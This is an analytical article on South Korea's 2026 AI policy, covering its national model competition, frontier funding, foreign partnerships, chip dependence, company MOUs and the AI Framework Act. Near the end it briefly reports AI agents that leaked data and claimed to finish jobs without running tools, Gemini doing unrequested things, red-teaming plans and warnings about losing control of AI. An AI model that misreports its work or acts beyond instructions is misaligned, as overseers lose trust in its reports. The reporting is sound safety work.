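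The rule does little to secure supply, because Alibaba can't take back an openly licensed encoder that Naver has already downloaded. It does more to build skills, since a team that has trained every part of a model knows how to improve it. The rule can also be defended on security grounds, because outsiders can't easily tell what an imported part has learned. But the ministry's idea of independence is rather narrow, since it disqualifies a model for using a free Chinese component while training all the others on American processors.

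### How the models score

The next table gives the teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of AI models. The scores come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026).

| Team | Model | Score, August 2026 | As a share of 65 | Position |
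|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 72% | Eliminated in August |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 57% | In third round |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 54% | In third round |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 48% | In third round |

A model would need about 62 points to reach 95% of Fable's score, so the three remaining teams were far short. The comparison is rough because the Korean scores are three months older, and the index may have changed in between. Scores also aren't proportional to usefulness, since a model with half the points may summarise a document just as well but fail completely at a long programming job.

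Motif had the best index score of the four, and the ministry ranked its model tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, but Motif came last overall. The index counted for only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points. Simple scaling compresses the differences because even the best models score far below 100 on the index.

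Expert reviews and user tests made up 60 points, and second vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif's model had done less well on usability. Usability is a fair thing to measure in a project meant to put AI into offices and factories, but it fits badly with a target defined by performance. The ministry didn't publish each team's marks. Motif objected and asked for them, but said it didn't want its place back.

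There was also suspicion of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to the tests. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

Lim Woo-hyung, LG's co-head of AI research, explained the company's low score by saying that LG had to build a much larger model to compete with the leaders and that slower progress was part of testing the technology at that size (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). SK Telecom also built a larger model, A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), up from 519 billion in its predecessor.

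The teams have had little computing power compared with their foreign rivals. Each had about 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 and was to get about 1,000 in the second, which the ministry estimates would cost 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent. The project had cost 200 billion won by September, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026).

According to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*, science minister Bae acknowledged in a Facebook post at the end of September that many workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Bae wanted the project's next goal to be AI that workplaces choose, rather than slightly higher benchmark scores.

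### A second, larger project

In October 2026 the ministry announced a separate "frontier AI" project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, more than twenty times the reported cost of the first project. Companies must match it with private investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the other 800 billion to training data. The state would take shares in the project, possibly through a company created for the purpose, so that the public could share in any profit.

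The GPU budget comes to 390 million won per GPU, about seven times Yonhap's estimate for the processors Huang promised in 2025. Vera Rubin is newer and more expensive, but the budget presumably also covers servers, networks and some years of operation.

Ryu says that 1,000 GPUs per team can't close the gap and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources. He has also lowered the target, telling reporters that matching the richest American companies would be "unrealistic" but that Korea could get close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) describes the goal more ambitiously, as overtaking the open models of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

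The first project continues alongside this one, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. Its third round runs to the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to name two finalists in mid-February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) reports that officials want to score the third round against a "moving target" because AI agents, hard reasoning and coding became much more important during the second round.

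The timetable is awkward for the teams because the ministry planned to invite bids for the frontier project as soon as parliament approved the 2027 budget in December, two months before it picks the finalists. Jie (2026) explains in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* that the finalists won't get frontier money automatically and that companies outside the competition may apply. This gives Motif and Naver another chance, which seems sensible given Motif's score. But a company could also win the eighteen-month competition and then lose the larger frontier funding to a company it had beaten.

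Some experts doubt that Korea needs both projects. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer a successful frontier model to the national foundation models. He would concentrate resources on the frontier. Bae answers that many industries need cheaper, faster or more specialised models. He is right about the need, but developers can often make a small specialised model from a large one, so the need doesn't settle whether the state should run two programmes.

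### Foreign models inside Korean companies

The conglomerates that build Korean models also buy and sell foreign ones. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, signed a partnership with Anthropic at the San Francisco summit in July 2026. It will use Claude to help Samsung companies reorganise their work around AI, and will promote it to other Korean businesses. Nam reports that Samsung SDS will also train specialists, called Applied AI Engineers, to install and run Claude for customers.

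That training could tie companies to Claude more firmly than the licences do. A business can end a subscription in a month, but its engineers will have connected the model to its databases, written instructions for it and learned where it makes mistakes. They would have to redo much of this work for another model. Samsung SDS is also a pilot partner in OpenAI's cyber-security programme, Daybreak. If it keeps both relationships, it can move customers between Claude and OpenAI's models more easily than they could move by themselves.

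SK expanded its partnership with Anthropic at the same summit, mainly in AI infrastructure. SK Telecom is one of the three teams left in the national competition, so SK is developing a rival to Claude while courting Anthropic as a partner for its data centres. These aims are compatible for SK because it earns money from chips and data centres whichever model succeeds.

Samsung puts Google's Gemini on its Galaxy phones, making Samsung both a major customer of Google and a supplier of its memory, according to Financial News. Hyundai agreed in January 2026 to work with Google DeepMind on the "brain" of Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas. These arrangements reach more people than office software does, because people who buy the phones or robots get the model without choosing it.

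OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Kakao, its partner since February 2025. Kakao has put ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app. OpenAI's Korean office, which opened in September 2025, has also begun testing ads in ChatGPT on some Korean users.

### What Koreans use

ChatGPT's mobile app had 18.8 million monthly users in Korea in October 2026, up 44% in a year, and time spent on it more than doubled. Claude came second with 2.1 million, fifteen times as many as a year before. SK Telecom's A. (pronounced "A-dot") lost 42.5% of its users and fell to about 1.07 million. 최 (2026) reports these figures in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* and notes that they exclude website use and don't measure Gemini use accurately, because many people reach it through Google's main app.

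A survey of 802 adults the same month found that 61% used ChatGPT and 59% used Gemini, a difference well within the margin of error (안 and 최, 2026, *①챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'⋯46% "이젠 검색엔진 덜 쓴다"*). Claude had 14%, A. 12%, and Chinese models together 5%. Respondents could name several services. The survey used an online panel, which probably overrepresents keen users, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

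Claude's share of spending appears to be higher than its share of users. It ranked second by revenue among AI apps on Korean iPhones in the first five months of 2026, ahead of Gemini, according to figures from the market researcher Sensor Tower reported in *앤트로픽 '클로드' 성장세, 韓 AI 앱 매출 2위⋯챗GPT 추격* (정, 2026).

Koreans were adopting foreign models because they liked them, and President Lee's meetings can't explain much of that adoption. ChatGPT already had 13 million app users in the month Lee first met Altman, and Claude was growing fast before Anthropic signed with Samsung SDS. The partnerships may matter more from now on, as companies choose systems for their whole workforces.

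The government's response is "AI for All", a free service for the public. Nam (2026) reports in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that the government chose consortiums led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to run the service and planned to launch it by the end of 2026. At least half of the models in each service must be Korean models that meet the national project's standard, and at least 30% must be Korean models from other companies. Foreign models can make up at most 20%, according to 서 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*.

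These quotas give Korean developers the many ordinary users they badly need, whose questions show where a model fails. But nobody has to use the service. ChatGPT is also free, and people who already have it on their phones will want a reason to switch. Links to Korean public services, hospitals or banks could provide one, and Kakao's consortium includes Seoul National University Hospital and Shinhan Bank.

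### Dependence by layer

A Korean company that uses Claude depends on Anthropic, on the cloud company whose machines run the model, and on the processors in those machines and the software they need. Switching to a Korean model removes the dependence on Anthropic, but the company usually still depends on the same processors and software.

| Layer | Main foreign suppliers | If supply stopped | Nearest substitutes |
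|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Nvidia | Installed GPUs keep working; expansion stalls | AMD; Korean AI chips, mainly for running models |
| Software for the processor | Nvidia | Installed versions keep working; updates end | AMD's and Korean chipmakers' own software, after rewriting |
| Cloud | AWS, Microsoft, Google | Services stop at once | Naver, KT, NHN, Kakao |
| Model | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Services stop at once | Another foreign model; Korean and Chinese open-weight models |

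The layers that would fail fastest are also the easiest to replace. If Anthropic doubled its prices, a customer could switch to OpenAI or Google, probably within weeks or months. The three compete hard enough that none can safely charge much more than the others for similar quality. Moving between clouds takes longer because a company has to transfer its data and rebuild its security settings.

A price rise by Nvidia would be harder to escape. If Vera Rubin cost 30% more than planned, the frontier project's 3.9 trillion won would buy about 7,700 GPUs instead of 10,000. AMD sells an alternative, but most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and must adapt and test them before they run well on other chips. Nvidia could also serve other customers first. It would lose little, since 10,000 GPUs are a tiny part of its annual sales, but a six-month delay would damage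 a project trying to catch up with rivals that improve every few months.

A supplier might also keep its best model for itself or for favoured customers. Switching to another company would help only if its model were about as good and available to Koreans. Most people would lose little, because last year's model can answer most everyday questions. In the October survey, 60% used AI to look things up and only 12% for programming. Software companies, laboratories and cyber-security teams would bear most of the harm, because a somewhat better model can finish jobs for them that a weaker one can't.

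US export limits are less likely than any of these but would be much worse, because they could cut off all the American substitutes at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies are all subject to American law. Contracts with three of them would protect a Korean business well if one supplier demanded too much, but would hardly help if the US government restricted exports.

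Such rules have so far favoured South Korea. The Biden administration's January 2025 plan to limit AI chip exports worldwide gave 18 allies, including Korea, almost unrestricted access, and the Trump administration dropped the plan that May. Korea's memory chips also give it strong protection, since Nvidia would need years to replace HBM from SK hynix and Samsung. A complete cut-off would badly hurt both the United States and Korea, so milder pressure seems more plausible, such as slower licensing during a tariff dispute. Such a threat could still win concessions, as Washington's tariff threats already have.

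If foreign chatbots stopped working in Korea, the country could probably keep a basic service going. Koreans spent 51 million hours in the ChatGPT app in October, which comes to about 69,000 people using it at any moment, and perhaps three times that at busy hours. That load would strain the 512 B200 GPUs set aside for AI for All. The roughly 21,000 GPUs the government had secured by November should be enough, if officials were willing to take them away from researchers for a while. Korean models would be a poorer replacement for companies that run AI agents all day, which need much more computing per person.

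### Korean AI chips

Korean start-ups including FuriosaAI, Rebellions and DEEPX make neural processing units (NPUs) for AI. The first two mainly sell chips for data centres, while DEEPX concentrates on chips for robots, cameras and other devices. These chips can replace Nvidia's more easily for running finished models than for training new ones, because training needs thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, and Nvidia has spent many years developing the hardware and software for this.

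The start-ups don't need to beat Nvidia at everything, because running models is still a large and growing part of the work. FuriosaAI reported in July 2025 that LG AI Research had chosen its RNGD chip for the EXAONE models, after tests in which the chip produced 2.25 times as much output per watt as the GPUs LG compared it with. Upstage also works with FuriosaAI, and the ministry counted this in Upstage's favour in the August evaluation.

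AI for All could bring more customers to the Korean chipmakers FuriosaAI, which belongs to Kakao's consortium, and Rebellions, which belongs to KT's. But the state is supporting the service with Nvidia GPUs, at least at first. Requiring part of the service to run on Korean chips would probably help domestic chipmakers more than another research grant, although the service might be slower while engineers dealt with problems.

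Korean NPUs still depend on foreign suppliers. FuriosaAI relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture RNGD, and chip designers everywhere depend on American design software. Rebellions uses Samsung's factories, which keeps more of the work in Korea. The agreement to combine AMD's processors with Korean NPUs should make the Korean chips easier to sell. It also gives Korea a second American supplier, which helps it bargain with Nvidia over prices but wouldn't protect it from an American export ban.

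### Early access for cyber defence

A few months' delay in getting an advanced AI model could matter most in cyber defence. Such a model can search software for security holes, and whoever finds a hole first can repair it or break in. If government agencies get a model before the public, they have time to fix their systems before criminals can use it.

안 reports that Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, said in September that his company was trying to give the Korean government fast access to its most advanced models. He said it was working with the Korea Internet & Security Agency and other public bodies. This programme is separate from Daybreak, in which Samsung SDS and other Samsung companies will be the first Korean users of OpenAI's cyber models. Other businesses would follow if the pilot went well.

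The access is valuable even if it creates reliance, because a government that refused it would still face attackers with powerful tools and would have less to defend itself with. But Kim described an effort, not a guaranteed right, and an agency that reorganised its defences around OpenAI's models could be exposed if access ended during a dispute. The models also have to examine a government system's code to find its weaknesses. If they do so on servers abroad, a foreign company may hold a list of Korea's weak points.

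The government is also paying for a Korean cyber-security model. Two groups applied in August, one led by Naver Cloud and LG CNS and the other by SK Telecom with Upstage, according to *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* (최, 2026). Naver and LG had planned separate bids but joined forces on the last day. The National Security Research Institute supports the Naver-LG group, which suggests that at least some officials want a model for systems they would not share with OpenAI.

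A Korean model will probably find fewer security flaws than the best American one. It could still be the right choice for military networks and other closed systems, where agencies can't send data outside, while OpenAI's models check widely used commercial software. Staff would have to use the Korean model regularly for it to work as a fallback, because they would need practice with it before an emergency.

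### Building or adopting

Kim Kyung-hoon doesn't object to the state's support for Korean rivals. Asked about it in September, he said that variety was always important and that Korea needed domestic models and models at different prices. He said public investment would also train people and strengthen the supply chain, which would help OpenAI in the long run. He hoped that Korean cloud companies would one day host OpenAI's models.

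He is probably sincere, partly because he risks so little by saying it. OpenAI's app has seventeen times as many users as SK Telecom's, so the company has no reason to fear Korean competition yet, and it can hire the people that Korea trains. Hosting OpenAI's models on Korean clouds would bring business to Naver or KT and could keep data in the country. OpenAI would still decide which versions to supply and on what terms, so Korea would gain more privacy and reliability than control.

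There is a serious argument that Korea, a country of 50 million people competing with the United States and China, should adopt foreign models instead of building its own. The argument starts with Ryu's own target. If 4.7 trillion won of public money and as much again from companies can at best produce something close to China's top open models, Korea could download those models for free. Most of the economic benefit of AI should come from using it well in factories, hospitals and offices, and the same money would pay for a lot of training, data and equipment there. Korean engineers could adapt the open models to Korean needs, and no foreign company could switch off a copy running on a Korean server.

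Its weakness is that it assumes free models will remain available. Alibaba and Moonshot publish their models because it suits them, and either could stop, or Beijing could make them stop. Korea could keep the old versions, but they would fall behind within a year or so. Korea's armed forces and many of its agencies can't comfortably rely on Chinese models in any case, however good they are. A country that has never trained a large model would need years to learn how, while its rivals kept advancing.

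This is a good reason for Korea to keep a few teams that can train large models, but a weaker reason to demand that they reach the frontier or to forbid them from using open components. Upstage and Motif have shown that small companies can produce respectable models with modest support, and that ability would be worth having as insurance even if most Koreans kept using ChatGPT.

The frontier project costs far more than that, but Korea can afford it. The public share equals about four days of SK hynix's revenue at its third-quarter rate. More than four-fifths of the money would go to computing, which researchers and companies could use for other work if the model performed worse than hoped. They would have to do so quickly, because GPUs lose much of their value within five years.

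## Deals with single companies compared with treaties and common rules

South Korea also works through other governments, UN bodies and its own AI law, but most of Lee's meetings have led to separate agreements with individual companies. The obvious advantage of these agreements is that they can be made quickly. BlackRock and Google DeepMind each signed an MOU with the science ministry on the day their leaders met Lee. According to 김 (2026), *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*, the ministry's MOU with Anthropic took about four months, from a conversation between Bae and Amodei in India in February 2026 to the signing in June.

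A treaty takes much longer than a deal with a single company. Korea and the European Union began negotiating a digital trade agreement in October 2023 and signed it in June 2026, around the time of the Brussels summit that Lee describes in 청와대's *브뤼셀에서 확인한 EU의 저력, 함께 새 도약의 미래를 열겠습니다* (2026). AI companies replace their models several times in that time. Korea's constitution also requires parliament to consent to treaties that impose large costs on the state or concern legislative matters.

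An MOU is quick to sign because it has little legal force, whether Korea signs it with a company or a government. Kendall reports in *Korea and Singapore Forge AI Partnership* that the two countries signed a joint declaration and five MOUs on 2 March 2026, immediately after an 80-minute summit. Korea can therefore reach agreements with governments quickly too, if it accepts equally weak promises.

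Dealing with companies separately also lets a government use their rivalry, because an official who has one company's promise can ask the next to match it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to cooperate with Korea on AI safety between 27 April and 18 June 2026, the last two a day apart, but there is little sign that the three tried to outdo one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered help with testing models in Korean, and OpenAI had already signed agreements with the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan.

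The companies can use the same tactic, since many governments want AI companies to open offices and build data centres in their countries. Anthropic opened offices in Japan, India and Australia before it came to Seoul.

### Terms the public can't read

The full texts of the science ministry's MOUs with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't appear to be public. Koreans have to rely on summaries from the ministry and the companies, and their summaries of the DeepMind MOU differ.

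Publishing the MOUs might not fully show what the companies agreed to do. When OpenAI signed with Korea's AI Safety Institute on 17 June 2026, the two sides left the tasks and timetable to later talks, according to 김 (2026), in *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대*. Readers would also need the papers from those talks to know what OpenAI had committed to.

Parliament doesn't vote on such MOUs, but its members can ask for documents afterwards, as the ruling-party lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon did in September when he obtained figures on the safety institute's staff and equipment. That is probably enough scrutiny for an exchange of research advice, but it is too little for an agreement that gives a company public data or commits the state to building infrastructure, because lawmakers would learn the terms only after the ministry had signed.

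The government has some good reasons for secrecy. If other companies learn that it made one company an unusually generous offer, they will ask for the same, and a seller may reasonably want to keep its prices private. Neither reason applies to a promise of ten engineers or a joint safety test. Publishing such promises would also strengthen them slightly, because breaking them would be more embarrassing.

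A public text would be particularly useful when an executive leaves, because a successor could still ignore it but couldn't plausibly claim not to know about it. Some of Nvidia's commitments may rest on Huang's verbal assurances, and the only evidence that Hassabis promised ten engineers is Kim's account of a private conversation.

### Britain and Japan

Britain also makes agreements with individual companies, but it publishes them. The government put its MOUs with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025) on its website. They are voluntary and mostly vague, so Britain can't enforce them any better than Korea can enforce its own, but British lawmakers and journalists can read the terms.

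DeepMind made firmer promises to Britain than to Korea. It promised British scientists priority access to several of its research tools and said it would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. In Korea it mostly promised to explore collaborations. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, Britain obtained these terms without a large memory-chip maker, so Korea's chips don't seem to have earned it special treatment from DeepMind.

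Japan resembles Korea more closely. Its safety institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, eight months before the Korean ministry did, and had one with OpenAI before Korea's institute did. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines, unlike Korea's. Since both countries got similar agreements, neither Korea's stricter law nor its chips can have made much difference to whether these companies signed.

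### What Lee and Hassabis said about global rules

President Lee raised the limits of such deals when he met Hassabis on 27 April 2026. In the part of the meeting open to reporters, he wondered whether AI would benefit humanity or might attack people and threaten world peace. He also said he had heard that Google's Gemini sometimes did things nobody had asked for, and asked whether this was a bug. According to Asia Business Daily, Hassabis answered that imprecise instructions can lead a model in a slightly different direction. He added that people would need safety mechanisms they could control as AI became more autonomous.

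This account of President Lee's conversation with Hassabis comes from Kim Yong-beom's briefing. In Lee Sung Jun's English version, President Lee said the world needed international norms for the safe use of AI and that these seemed to be "severely lacking". Hassabis agreed, but thought competition between companies and the rivalry between the United States and China made such norms hard to establish. He wanted countries to share at least a minimum set of guardrails, covering AI from its design onwards.

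Hassabis then said that a few countries urgently needed to cooperate on a comprehensive framework. The English version lists them as "Korea, the U.S., and Singapore". "The U.S." may be a mistranslation, because the United States is an odd choice for a group meant to get around US–China rivalry, and Britain would make more sense.

His diagnosis seems right, but his own employer, Google, is one of the companies whose competition makes common rules difficult. Google could accept stricter testing in Korea without waiting for Washington and Beijing, though President Lee doesn't seem to have asked for that. The MOU the ministry signed the same day commits DeepMind only to collaborate with the Korean AI Safety Institute "on research and best practices", in Google DeepMind's words.

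Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence by about 2030 and thought it would change society more than the Industrial Revolution had. When President Lee brought up unemployment, Hassabis said the effect on jobs was hard to predict, but that the world needed a new economic model to deal with the distribution of wealth.

President Lee said he had been talking about basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for more than 20 years, and asked whether AI had now made it necessary. Hassabis agreed it was needed. According to ANKASAM's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*, he also suggested the state could provide basic services such as housing, education, transport and health care, while using the principles of capital markets. He proposed using some of the gains from robots to support the workers who train them.

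Hassabis's support may help President Lee politically, but Google offered no money. A basic income of 100,000 won ($75) a month for 50 million people would cost 60 trillion won a year, about 7% of planned public spending for 2027. Korea would have to raise that through taxes. To make foreign AI companies pay a larger share, it would need a tax law and probably some agreement with their home governments, which would certainly object.

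### What the safety agreements have produced

As far as is known, DeepMind's work with the Korean AI Safety Institute had produced no published result by early December 2026. In June the two were still discussing a safety framework and testing methods, according to ZDNet Korea. The later agreements are a little more specific. OpenAI and the institute planned to test models for safety and false statements using the institute's Korean-language data. Anthropic's agreement includes "red teaming" AI agents (deliberately trying to make them misbehave) and quickly sharing information about cyber threats.

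The institute's most useful published work so far came from cooperation with another government. On 15 June it released a report with Singapore's safety institute on whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary tasks. Agents that were good at the tasks often handled data carelessly, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the necessary tools. The models are identified only as A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent can't tell which ones to avoid.

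Before that, the institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models over 16 months but published little more than their names and the kinds of test. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, now plans to publish almost everything unless the company refuses. This is a big improvement, but a company has the most reason to refuse when its model does badly. Such a veto is hard to avoid when companies cooperate voluntarily.

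Korea's own resources are a bigger obstacle. ZDNet Korea compared the institute with Britain's AI Security Institute in October.

| | Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 6 evaluators | More than 100 |
| Computing | 5 GPU servers | National computing resources |
| Budget for 2026 | 8.9 billion won | About 121.6 billion won |
| Position | Part of a state research institute, ETRI | Part of the government |

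AI companies give the British institute new models before release. The institute checks whether these models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether users can get around their safeguards. In October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. If Google gave Korea the same access, a team of six with five servers could do only a small part of that work.

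The government could fix the institute's shortages without any company's help. Matching Britain's budget would cost about 113 billion won more a year, or 2.4% of the 4.7 trillion won planned for the frontier AI project. The institute has 40 GPUs if each of its servers holds eight, while the government had secured about 21,000 by November. Skilled evaluators are harder to find, especially while AMD and the model developers are hiring the same people. Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Framework Act so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments.

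Kim Myung-joo hopes Korea could test models as a neutral third country if the United States and China couldn't inspect each other's. The role is attractive, but Korea is an American ally that sells chips to both countries, and Beijing might not regard it as neutral. Kim's institute would also need a record of published tests that other governments trusted.

Japan's and South Korea's AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean side presented its work on red teaming for models that handle images and sound as well as text.

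### Agreements between governments

Korea wants some things that no company can promise. On 17 June 2026, when Anthropic opened its Seoul office, a headline that 김 links to quoted a prediction that an export control affecting the company would soon be resolved. The US government sets export controls, so Anthropic's MOU with a Korean ministry can't lift one.

Korea's main agreement on AI with the US government is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two countries signed on 29 October 2025, when Lee and President Trump met in Gyeongju. It covers AI, quantum computing and other technologies, and includes cooperation between their AI testing institutes. The White House published the text, but the deal is only a memorandum of understanding, and Trump's later threat to raise tariffs on Korean goods shows that even a published deal with Washington may provide little security.

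*AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military alliance should grow into a technology alliance covering AI, chips and energy. A technology alliance with firm terms on export licences would protect Korea better than agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, but it would also bring Korea closer to Washington's position on global rules. *오픈AI·앤트로픽, UN서 'AI 인간 통제 상실' 경고…美는 규제 반대* (박, 2026) reports that at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei warned that people could lose control of AI, while the United States opposed regulation.

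Lee's own international project is the Global AI Hub, which is meant to spread the benefits of AI. Korea plans to host it with the World Health Organization, the UN Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Attends G7, Calls for All Nations to Share AI Benefits* reports that he also told G7 leaders in June that a gap in technology must not lead to a gap in growth.

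The Hub could help poorer countries choose and adapt AI systems, and the UN agencies know those countries well. But the Hub has no power to make rules for AI companies. Lee asked Hassabis to make DeepMind a key partner, and Hassabis replied that he hoped Google could take part. If the Hub relies on DeepMind's models, it will depend on the same kind of voluntary promise as Korea's own agreements do.

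Technical standards are a slower route to common rules. In June 2026 Korea's standards agency signed an MOU with its counterparts in Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada to draft AI definitions and test methods together. The Korea Times' *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026) reports that the agencies want to submit these drafts to the international committee that sets AI standards. Such standards are voluntary at first, but laws and large customers often require them later. They then apply to every supplier, including companies whose representatives never met the president.

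| Route | Example | Is the full text public? | Role of Korea's parliament | If a party breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU with a company | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Apparently not | No vote | Usually embarrassment only |
| MOU with a government | Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Yes | No vote | Diplomatic pressure |
| Treaty | EU–Korea digital trade agreement, June 2026 | Yes | Consent | Formal dispute procedure |
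| National law | AI Framework Act, January 2026 | Yes | Passed it and can amend it | Fines and orders to comply |

### The AI Framework Act

Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, already binds foreign AI developers when their conduct abroad affects the Korean market or Korean users. A large foreign company must appoint a domestic representative if it has no address or office in Korea. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026) explains that this duty applies to companies with total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. A company fined for violating certain government orders must also appoint one.

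The company's representative in Korea reports to the science ministry on safety measures and is responsible for the accuracy of documents. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the company is liable. Officials therefore have someone in Korea to deal with, regardless of who runs the company.

By August 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had completed the process. Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, while OpenAI hadn't finished registering, according to ZDNet Korea. OpenAI has a Korean office, but a ministry official said it may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service.

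Industry observers thought the companies had delayed registering partly because they were already talking to the science ministry and didn't see registration as urgent. If so, company-by-company diplomacy has slightly weakened the common rule. The ministry also has conflicting tasks, because it enforces the Act against the same companies it wants GPUs, research and investment from. In August, it responded to the delay by planning a meeting by the end of the year to hear why the companies were late and encourage them to register.

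The penalties are unlikely to make companies comply quickly. Failing to appoint a representative carries a flat fine of 20 million won ($15,000), less than half the average price of a GPU in Yonhap's estimate for the Korean order. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won. The ministry has also promised to wait at least a year before it investigates or fines companies, so fines could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. But the duties already apply, as the lawyer Lee Geun-woo stresses in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026).

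IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the framework "largely an empty shell", which is fair as a description of the fines. It objects partly because the representative rule exempts all but the largest foreign companies, but the rule still covers OpenAI and Google. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Suspending a chatbot with millions of Korean users would hurt its owner far more than any fine, but the number of users would also make a minister hesitate to order it.

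The Act's special safety duties cover only very large systems. One condition is that training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. A team in the national model competition that ran its 768 state-supplied B200 GPUs for six months at 40% of their rated speed would reach only about a tenth of that threshold. For now, the duties will therefore probably apply mainly to foreign developers, which could lead the US government to complain of discrimination. The threshold may also miss some foreign models, since developers keep getting better models from the same amount of computing.

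Lawmakers have noticed some of the gaps, and between late June and early August 2026 they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One opposition bill would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that the Act still didn't make clear who had which duties, or how victims could get redress when an agent caused an accident, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

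Stricter rules could reduce the companies' goodwill toward Korea. Britain has ruled out an AI law of its own, apparently because it fears that one would only block its access to the most advanced models, according to *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"* (진, 2026). Korea's experience is mildly reassuring, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed safety agreements after the Framework Act took effect. But the ministry hadn't fined anyone under the Act by then, and the companies had given Korea much less access to their unreleased models than Britain.
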